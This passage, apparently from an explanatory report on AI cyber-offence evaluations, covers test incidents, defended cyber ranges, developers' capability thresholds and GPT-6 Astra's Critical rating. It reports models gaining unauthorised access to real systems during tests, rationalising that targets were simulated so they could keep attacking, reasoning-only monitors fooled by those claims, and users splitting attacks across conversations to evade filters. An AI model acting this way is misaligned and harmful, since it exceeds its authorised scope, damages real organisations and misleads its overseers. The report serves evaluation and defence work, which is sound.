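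Other tests went wrong by accident. Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test. OpenAI reports a similar fault in tests run by Irregular, where a fictional target shared its name with a real website.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Those incidents account for six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. This rate isn't comparable with AISI's one in twelve, because Anthropic searched every cyber transcript in which it thought a model could have got online, and in many of them the model may never have done so. The search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents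 of similar severity.

#### Did the agents think it was a simulation?

An agent that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise has made a factual mistake, which is much less worrying than knowingly attacking a real company. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have made this mistake, because their written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that conclusion.

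Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

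AISI's researchers reached a similar view of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of a real problem even when the model reasons that its targets are simulated.

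Newer models sometimes behave better than older ones and sometimes worse. In Anthropic's replication of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What evaluators changed

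AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it made three changes before resuming most of its evaluation work around 1 October: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and a team that wants it has to justify it.

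WDEZ reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own. Irregular also paused the affected tests.

Live monitoring would probably have made the biggest difference at AISI. The institute's general security systems detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped everything within about an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise told Muncaster that detection after the fact won't be enough (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026).

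The monitor has to evaluate the model's actions, though, as well as its account of them. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents, and its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews the model's written reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that the environment was simulated as true.

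Evaluators can't rely on instructions either. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against depending solely on prompts or built-in safeguards to contain a model. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. AISI's incident supports the warning, since the agents' instructions did mark some systems as off limits.

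#### The cost of testing offline

An agent without internet access is easier to contain but less like a real intruder. It has only the tools the evaluator installed, so it may fail because it lacks one that a human attacker could quickly download.

Evaluators can stock the range with tools and documentation in advance, or allow connections only to approved sites. AISI is building detailed network controls of this kind to keep some realism. But evaluators still have to predict what the agent will need, which is hardest for the most capable models because they may try approaches the evaluators haven't thought of.

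The change also complicates comparisons over time. If a model's score falls when it goes offline, the new score may be too low because the model lost useful tools, or the old score may have been too high because the model could look up answers. To help separate these explanations, an evaluator could run the same model on a private range with and without approved downloads. Since nobody has published the range's solution, the evaluator could attribute most of any difference to the tools.

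### Who checks a private test?

Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination, but outsiders then can't check them for easy shortcuts or for a grader that accepts false successes. The public knows about the misconfigured router in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it. A less careful evaluator, or one that depended on a developer for income, might not have noticed or disclosed the fault.

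This is a serious objection, but publishing everything would be worse for most of these tests. Once a solution is online, developers may accidentally train on it, and nobody can reliably remove it from the models trained on it. A test that took five months of expert work, such as Zero Energy, could lose much of its value within one generation of models. Publishing a full solution to a realistic range would also give readers a worked example of an attack.

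Evaluators can let others check their work without publishing tasks still in use. They can give a second institution access to the range, publish tasks after retiring them, and release the result of every run. UK AISI and CAISI already test some models together, and outside experts reviewed the design of Zero Energy.

The investigations of the 2026 incidents offer another precedent. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine private transcripts on its premises for six days in total. When the reviewers pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI gave them a more complete set. A benchmark's owner could open its tasks and transcripts to reviewers in the same way. Reviewers would still depend on the owner to show them everything, so they would need enough time and access to notice what was missing.

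## What do the results say about defended and real networks?

Even a flawless test shows only what an agent can do to the test network, and most ranges are easier to attack than a company with its own security staff. After Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Some researchers have since added defenders to ranges to find out. Some evidence also comes from outside ranges, including a test on a copy of AISI's own research platform and a real espionage campaign.

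### What most ranges leave out

Most ranges have no defenders who respond to an attack. A defender can shut an attacker out, and can also take away access the attacker already has. Suppose an agent attacking Harrow Tiles controls the web server and is using the delivery login. If an administrator notices and changes the password, the agent has to notice that the login no longer works and make a new plan. Defenders should therefore lower scores in general, and lower them most for agents that recover badly from failure.

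Most ranges also have no penalty for raising an alarm, so a failed attempt uses up only tokens. The earlier agent, which succeeds on 90% of its attempts and retries each failed step once, finishes about 74% of its 30-step runs. If every failed attempt had a one-in-five chance of setting off an alarm that ended the run, the agent would finish about 43%.

Ending the run at the first alarm is probably too harsh, since real security staff miss or dismiss many alarms. An evaluator could instead let the run continue and report the completion rate along with the number of alarms and the time of the first one.

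Ordinary users could raise or lower a score. Staff reuse passwords and make mistakes, which gives an attacker routes that no designer planned. They also change passwords, switch off computers and report odd behaviour. Their everyday activity sets off false alarms too, and a defender has to sort these from the real ones.

The scale and disorder of real networks also both hinder and help agents. A network with thousands of hosts has more dead ends that waste an agent's budget, but also more neglected machines to attack. Designers can imitate some of this clutter with decoy hosts, as in AgentCyberRange. Size alone does not seem to defeat agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a penetration test of a university network with 8,000 hosts, in which a multi-agent system outperformed nine of the ten human participants.

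### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

In their own experiments, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a second language model agent into the range to defend it. The defender reads the logs and can block connections, change passwords or isolate a host while the attack is under way. The researchers used three tiers of networks:

- The lowest tier is two training networks from the company Hack The Box, the larger of which has 15 machines and 27 flags. Customers can't install defenders on them, so the researchers used them only to check that their attacker worked.
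- The middle tier is eight MHBench networks with 2 to 30 hosts. Each run lasts up to 60 minutes.
- The highest tier is two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military and government teams. One imitates a technology company with about 20 hosts. The other imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 hosts between them.

The score on the lower two tiers is the number of flags captured. On the highest tier, it is the number of hosts the attacker gains full control of, and the researchers also record how long the attack takes.

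The attacker in every defended run was Claude Opus 4.6, which has since fallen well behind the best models. Without defenders, it captured 14 of the 27 flags on the larger training network and 67 of 164 on MHBench. (It reached 19 in one run on the training network, but only by looking up published solutions.)

#### Results on MHBench

The researchers tried three ways of placing defenders on two of the MHBench networks:

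| Defence | Flags captured, 6 hosts | Flags captured, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, protecting one host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the host |
| A separate defender on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with full control of every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one host achieved little because the attacker had other routes. The small network has two web servers with the same weakness, so the attacker used the unprotected one. The large network has ten such servers. A defender with an attack graph could have seen in advance that protecting any one of them would leave the databases or office computers behind the others exposed.

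On the large network, the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, so the zeros in the last two rows overstate their success. The same defense would protect Harrow's web server but stop customers from ordering tiles. The experiment did not score whether the network remained usable. An evaluator could add a simulated customer who tries to place an order every few minutes, and count the orders that fail.

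Timing also mattered. The defenders usually finished securing the hosts within 15 minutes, while the attacker had needed more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag on either undefended network. A faster attacker might have broken in before the defenders finished.

#### Results on the larger exercises

The researchers tested two models as defenders on the CYBER RANGES exercises: Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

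| Network | Defender | Hosts captured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 6 of 13 | 5.1 hours |
| Technology company | None, second session | 11 of 13 | 4.2 hours |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12.2 hours |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4.8 hours |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None, first session | 3 of 15 | 4.2 hours |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None, all sessions | 16, including hosts beyond the original 15 | About 48 hours |
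| Healthcare provider and agency | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6.9 hours |
| Healthcare provider and agency | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4.7 hours |

On the technology company's network, the attacker took control of the central account system despite the Opus defender. The defender had changed passwords across the company but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords. The attacker, which had lost its access, found them there and used them to get back in. Undefended ranges seldom test this kind of recovery.

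The researchers credit the Opus defender with cutting the number of captured hosts by 45%, from 11 to 6. The 11 comes from whichever of two undefended sessions was more successful for the attacker. The other also ended at six hosts, because some computers crashed. The longer attack is better evidence that the defender helped, although it too comes from a single run.

On the other network, the attacker captured 16 hosts in about 48 hours without a defender and none in less than seven hours with one. The difference in time makes comparing these totals misleading. The first undefended session, in which the attacker captured three hosts in about four hours, is a fairer comparison.

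The alias2-mini result makes even that difference hard to interpret. This defender put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and it watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The attacker still captured nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. So some of the difference between three hosts and none may be chance. The evidence that the Opus defender made a difference is stronger, since according to the logs it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later.

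A defender can detect an attack quickly and still fail to stop it. On the technology company's network, alias2-mini noticed suspicious activity after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But alias2-mini did not change any passwords and later locked itself out, so the attacker captured as many hosts as it had without a defender. Ranking the two by time to detection alone would have placed alias2-mini first, even though Opus 4.6 was the better defender.

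#### What the defended runs can support

According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. This range leaves out the weaker defences, against which the attacker still captured four of six flags, 18 to 21 of 30 flags, and 11 of 13 hosts.

The conditions also favoured the defenders. On the two larger exercises, they had administrator passwords, a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start. Real defenders usually know their own network too, but they don't know when an attack will begin. The attacker set off thousands of alerts, which the researchers think made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a realistic opponent. All the researchers work for CYBER RANGES or for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the tests, so an independent replication would be valuable.

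Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a range with an AI defender will stay difficult because the defender improves along with the attacker. That may be true, but a changing defender makes scores harder to compare over time. If this year's attacker captures 40% of the hosts and next year's captures 40% against a newer defender, attackers may have improved a great deal or not at all. An evaluator could test attackers against one fixed defender to keep scores comparable, and also against a current one.

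### Evidence from outside the standard ranges

#### A replica of the Equifax breach

Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful runs on MHBench's Equifax network, the model immediately recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote a working exploit for it without looking anything up. The attackers in the real Equifax breach had also used a publicly known flaw, which the company had not yet fixed.

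People built the network, set the goal and provided a machine with standard tools, but they did not direct the attack. Anthropic published full transcripts, so outsiders can check what the model did. Two successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 77%. Equifax was also one of the networks on which the model did better. Without the special toolkit, the model made no progress on five of the nine networks.

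Sonnet 4.5 may also have remembered the attackers' route through the network, as well as the flaw, because journalists and investigators have described the Equifax breach in great detail. An intruder could use knowledge of the flaw against any company that had not updated its software, but the route would differ. Testing the model on a disguised copy of the network would help to show how much it was planning and how much it was remembering.

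#### AISI's own cloud platform

AISI's test on its research platform was closer to a real target because nobody had designed the platform as an exercise. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for faults in a staging copy of the platform, which had the same protections but no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, so the test did not cover breaking in from outside.

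AISI found the misconfiguration behind the five-step chain with two of its three methods. In one, an agent explored the platform alone after AISI's engineers had built the test around it. In the other, a security researcher approved every action and followed the best leads by hand. The price of under £150 covers tokens but not staff time, so it understates the total cost.

The remaining method was to have a model review the platform's source code. It was the easiest to set up but took the most staff time overall, because experienced engineers had to check the model's long list of possible faults. Many were less serious than reported, and some were deliberate choices by AISI.

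AISI's engineers confirmed the chain and fixed the fault, so the weakness was real. But outsiders can't repeat the test or see how much guidance the model received, because AISI has not published the transcripts or named the model.

The test also shows that the number of alarms depends on the monitoring system, so any alarm count needs to name the system used. A basic commercial system reported none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one identified some of it as abnormal.

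#### Do models help people who aren't experts?

Range tests measure what an agent can do alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI helps people who carry out the attacks themselves. AISI commissioned the trial from the research organisation RAND. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI tools and had everyone attempt cybersecurity challenges, including three complete attack chains.

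Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and the researchers suggest that AI mainly gave them the basic skills and motivation to get started.

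A gain of 18 points would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size can't easily distinguish it from chance. If the trial had 80 novices, 40 in each group, and about half of them finished, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 points. The results are stronger evidence against a very large benefit on the easiest chain than against a moderate one.

Refusals also reduced the benefit of AI. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask again three or more times. The trial therefore reflects the public versions of the models better than their full ability.

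Random assignment makes this trial the best-controlled evidence here, but it is out of date. It ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A novice with those models had to understand the attack well enough to combine the models' advice. By December, a novice might be able to hand the whole task to an agent running an unrestricted copy of a leading model. A new trial would have to measure whether novices can set up such an agent and recognise when it has gone wrong.

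#### A real espionage campaign

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 real organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the attackers. Anthropic later cited the campaign, together with the Equifax result, as a reason to give defenders better AI tools.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion. Those percentages don't show who did the planning, because a person who selects the target and decides when to move from exploring a network to attacking it may determine the operation's course in very little time. Claude also sometimes reported logins that did not work, so someone had to check its results.

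The company could see how the attackers used its model, which gave it unusually direct evidence of how they worked. But it did not name the victims or publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The campaign shows that attackers have used agents for much of a real intrusion. Researchers can't calculate a success rate to compare with one from a range, because nobody outside the operation knows how many attempts failed or why.

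### Was the alarm overstated?

In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Mythos and reached a mixed conclusion. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, so the index is good evidence of progress in exploit writing but only indirect evidence about attacks on whole networks.

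It was less clear how much Mythos Preview helped to find new flaws in practice. The number of publicly recorded flaws rose sharply after Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to the notes on the review at jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research, spending on the search rose at the same time. The better model may therefore account for only part of the increase.

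Several security practitioners were also sceptical that spring. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one researcher with early access said that AI had for months or years been finding more bugs than people could deal with, and that the difficulty was in checking them and fixing them without breaking anything. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of the flaws that models identified in products from the security company Palo Alto Networks were false positives, although the rate fell as the models learned about the company's systems.

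False positives are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A defender has to investigate every report and test every repair, while an attacker can try a supposed weakness and move on if it doesn't work. A defended network reduces this advantage because each failed attempt may set off an alarm. The practitioners' experience is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly make software safer, but a weaker reason to doubt that it helps attackers.

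By December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had evidence from much stronger models. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the day AISI released the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks. It is most concerned about organisations that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

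The same assessment warns against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Consistent with this caution, Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Astra did take over Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened, but that network had some protections switched off and a misconfigured router. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty, so evaluators need to list the protections that were working.

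In November, the NCSC also made a broader forecast, advising Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). No range result could confirm this forecast, because it depends on what hostile governments intend to do as well as what models can do.

Epoch AI and the NCSC disagree less than the tone of their conclusions suggests. In June, Epoch mainly doubted how much Mythos had improved the search for software flaws. Six months later, the NCSC was responding to models that had taken over a whole network. The Zero Energy results don't resolve Epoch's question, but they make it much harder to argue that leading models threaten only small, neglected networks.

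We do not yet know how much a live defence would help against these newer models. The NCSC expects defenders could probably detect such attacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. The Opus 4.6 defender, on a different network and against a weaker attacker, needed 48 minutes to detect and block an intrusion. Harrow Tiles would not find out until the morning because its bookkeeper goes home at five, but a company with staff on duty all night might have time to respond.

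## What capability thresholds exist, and what evidence has triggered them?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government requires extra protections for a model. OpenAI has two such thresholds for cyberattacks, Google has one, and Anthropic has none. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at its higher threshold, "Critical". Most of the evidence OpenAI gave concerned finding and exploiting software flaws. The best evidence that Astra could also plan and run a whole attack came from AISI three months later.

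### What the thresholds require

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Each has two conditions, and a model reaches the threshold by meeting either one. The exploit condition concerns finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the operation condition concerns carrying out a whole attack.

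| Threshold | Exploit condition | Operation condition |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | It removes them by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" |
| Critical | It finds zero-days and writes working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with nobody intervening | Told only "a high level desired goal", it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" |

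The original attack on Harrow Tiles relied on a publicly known weakness, a reused password and a saved connection, on a network that nobody had tried hard to secure. An agent that completed it alone would have run an end-to-end attack, but would meet neither condition for Critical, because the attack used no zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), was not novel and did not face a hardened target. An agent that found a zero-day in the shop's software and then stopped would have shown some of the skill that the exploit condition requires, but no planning.

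The two conditions need different tests. ExploitBench and similar benchmarks only partly address the exploit condition, because they mostly supply a known flaw and test whether the agent can exploit it. FrontierCyber comes closer, since nobody plants a flaw for the agent to find. CyScenarioBench and cyber ranges are relevant to the operation condition. Most ranges have no active defenders, though, so finishing The Last Ones is good evidence that an agent can run an operation "end-to-end" and very little evidence that it can do so against "hardened" targets.

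OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before it uses the model widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified what a Critical standard of protection would be. Since OpenAI writes that standard, it also decides when the halt can end. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

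The framework's "Long-range Autonomy" category is closer to planning than either threshold is. It covers a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. But OpenAI lists it as a "Research Category", which it studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI therefore has thresholds for attacks that require planning, but none for planning skill itself.

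#### Google

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what an attacker would have had without generative AI.

This wording covers both exploits and operations. Google includes help with developing, preparing or executing an attack, so a model could reach the threshold by writing exploits for a skilled team or by planning an attack for a novice. The most direct test is a trial comparing people with and without access to the model, like the one RAND ran for AISI. Results from cyber ranges are less direct, because an evaluator still has to judge who would use the agent and what they could have achieved without it.

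Google sets an "alert threshold" below the capability level to give a warning before a model reaches it. For models that do reach the level, Google recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Stronger security would slow innovation, and Google doesn't recommend it, partly because it expects automated defence to offset some of the damage from a stolen model. When deciding whether to release a model, Google can also consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker protections. This is a reasonable way to estimate the added risk of one more release, but it means that one careless developer can lower the standard the next developer has to meet.

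For some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, Google also has a lower "tracked" level that brings lighter protections. It has no such level for cyberattacks.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, lists four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one covers automated research. None covers cyberattacks by people using the model. A model that is good at intrusions might also be better at sabotage, but the sabotage threshold also depends on how much people rely on the model and what they let it access.

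Anthropic handles cyber misuse through its usage rules, the filters on its public models and decisions about each release. It publishes cyber test results in its system cards, but it hasn't committed to act when a model reaches a particular score or ability. Even for the thresholds its policy does set, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed them.

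#### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the code and a Californian law. The framework treats cyber offence as one of four systemic risks. The other three are harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

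OpenAI describes cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them more damaging or easier for less skilled attackers. Its examples are "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Measuring the first two requires exploit tests, while measuring the last two requires cyber ranges.

OpenAI then divides cyber capability into three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, while Tier 2 resembles High but specifies substantial help to small organisations. The tiers' examples describe planning better than the thresholds do. The Tier 3 examples include "self-directed campaign orchestration" and adapting to a target's defences. The Tier 2 examples include long, stealthy campaigns and consistent performance. Stealth is hard to test on a range that doesn't count alarms, so existing ranges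 cover this part of Tier 2 badly.

The document also sets a much lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*, counting a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could therefore have to manage a model's risks under these rules even if the potential harm is far smaller than the harm the High and Critical thresholds were designed to address.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

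In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was preparing as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. Scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later.

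OpenAI didn't formally state which of the two conditions Astra had met. When it explained the rating in plain language, however, it described only the exploit condition, which it paraphrased as finding unknown flaws and exploiting them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Most of the evidence also concerns that condition.

#### Benchmarks built on known flaws

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is the best-known result but some of the weakest evidence, because the benchmark supplies published flaws and so can't show that a model finds new ones. Astra may also have remembered some of these flaws, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the same browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's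 score as 39%.

noze treats the fall from 100% to 39% as a measure of how much the older benchmark had flattered the model. That may be partly right, but the two numbers probably don't count the same thing. On the original benchmark, a flaw earns full credit if any one of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running the agent's own code. If 39% is the success rate per attempt, an agent with that chance on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). Much of the apparent fall could then come from the scoring. An evaluator would need the results of every attempt to tell.

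The most relevant result from the newer version was that Astra, while working on the assigned flaws, found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

#### Zero-days in real software

OpenAI also tested Astra directly on software with no known way in. Besides the browser that Astra broke into after 41 hours, OpenAI gave it the core of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. OpenAI ran these tests at a very high setting, with up to 64 copies of the model working as subagents.

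On a separate set of 22 challenges, nearly all involving zero-days, Astra succeeded at 10 and Sol at one. The targets resembled components of OpenAI's own systems, such as programs that read files or filter network traffic. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components because further layers of protection surround them. The result therefore adds to the number of systems Astra can exploit, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can exploit hardened ones.

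Irregular supplied the main outside evidence. In its tests, Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Astra found the browser flaw with one of the browser's main protections switched off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary installation. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Each part of the exploit condition has different support:

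| What the condition requires | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for zero-days | OpenAI's browser and operating system tests, and Irregular's findings | Very little |
| All severity levels | Flaws ranging from changing text messages without permission to reading and altering any data in a cloud database | OpenAI published no breakdown by severity |
| Many hardened critical systems | The browser and the operating system | Only two named categories of target, and no success on Irregular's fully hardened ones |
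| No human intervention | OpenAI's experts could not suggest ideas or directions | They noticed that the first browser lacked some protections and told Astra to try the official release |

The last doubt is minor, because the experts only changed the target and didn't tell Astra how to attack it. The weakest part is "many hardened", because OpenAI's table of thresholds doesn't define how many systems count as many or what makes a system hardened, and neither word has an obvious minimum.

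Irregular's negative finding doesn't refute the rating. OpenAI and Irregular chose different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI's own tests also gave Astra the source code and a great deal of computing, which may have brought out abilities that Irregular's tests did not. But if a model needs that much help to break into two hardened systems, the published results don't show that it can break into many. Inferring that it can is reasonable, and a cautious company should probably do so.

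#### The evidence about whole attacks

In September, OpenAI had much less evidence for the operation condition. The browser and operating system tests required long plans, but each involved one machine and ended once Astra controlled it. CyScenarioBench was the only test of a whole operation. Astra's success rate on it averaged 59%, and it solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. But the scenarios are private, so outsiders can't check whether any target was hardened, or whether Astra's strategies were novel or competent versions of familiar attacks.

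AISI's tests on Zero Energy filled part of this gap. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already given the newer model that rating at its November launch.

The models had only a goal and no planted route to it, so they had to develop their own techniques. This matches the phrase "high level desired goal" and, fairly well, the word "novel".

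The range fits "end-to-end" and "hardened" less well, because it had a faulty router, disabled protections and no security team. It is also only one network, while the condition refers to hardened targets in general. AISI's finding is still the best published support for the operation condition, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of targets. Results on Zero Energy also separate the models as OpenAI's ratings do, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, failed every run.

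Either condition is enough for the rating, so OpenAI didn't need this evidence to justify it. The evidence matters more for deciding what to protect against, because a model that also meets the operation condition is useful to people who lack an intruder's skills.

### What protections did the rating bring?

#### During development

After the August warning, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, restricted their access to networks and tools, and monitored everything Astra did as an agent, including its written reasoning. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. It also began requiring an alignment test before staff could use such a model.

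The pause was partial. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack in July, then resumed smaller-scale work. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. This may satisfy the rule about halting development, which applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard of protection. But neither the August nor the September announcement gives the date when OpenAI specified that standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it continued any development that the rule should have stopped.

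It is also unclear whether a "cannot rule out" finding should trigger the halt, or only a finding that the model has reached Critical. The two findings were less than four weeks apart for Astra, but they could be months apart for a model that is harder to assess.

#### After release

OpenAI released Astra to the public without its most advanced cyber abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code but blocked exploit creation.

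The model still has the ability, but OpenAI restricts its use through refusal training, filters that check requests and answers, and tighter limits on accounts it considers risky. A programme called Daybreak Blue relaxes some of these restrictions for approved defenders. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Approved users still face restrictions, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of offensive requests with Daybreak Blue.

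OpenAI ran an automated search for ways around these protections, one part of which used about 200,000 GPU-hours on Astra alone. The search found some methods that got help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has since added defences against them. Four outside companies found no methods that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. Their result is encouraging, but it can't show that a determined attacker with more time would also fail.

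Planning lets people split an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them across several conversations or accounts, which makes the misuse particularly hard to catch. OpenAI includes such people in its threat model. At Harrow, a user could ask Astra to explain a settings file on Monday and to fix a database connection on Thursday, and neither request would look like an intrusion. OpenAI has given its monitors a wider view of high-risk users' activity, which helps once it has identified them.

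A person has to understand an attack to divide it up in this way. Someone who needs the model to do the planning would have to reveal much more of the goal, which makes the filters more likely to catch the request. The protections therefore probably work better against novices than against skilled intruders.

A monitor also checks Astra for harmful actions the model takes on its own, and the monitor can pause or end a task. OpenAI added it because a Critical model could do damage without a malicious user. The two smaller models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, received a High rating and the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models.

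### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

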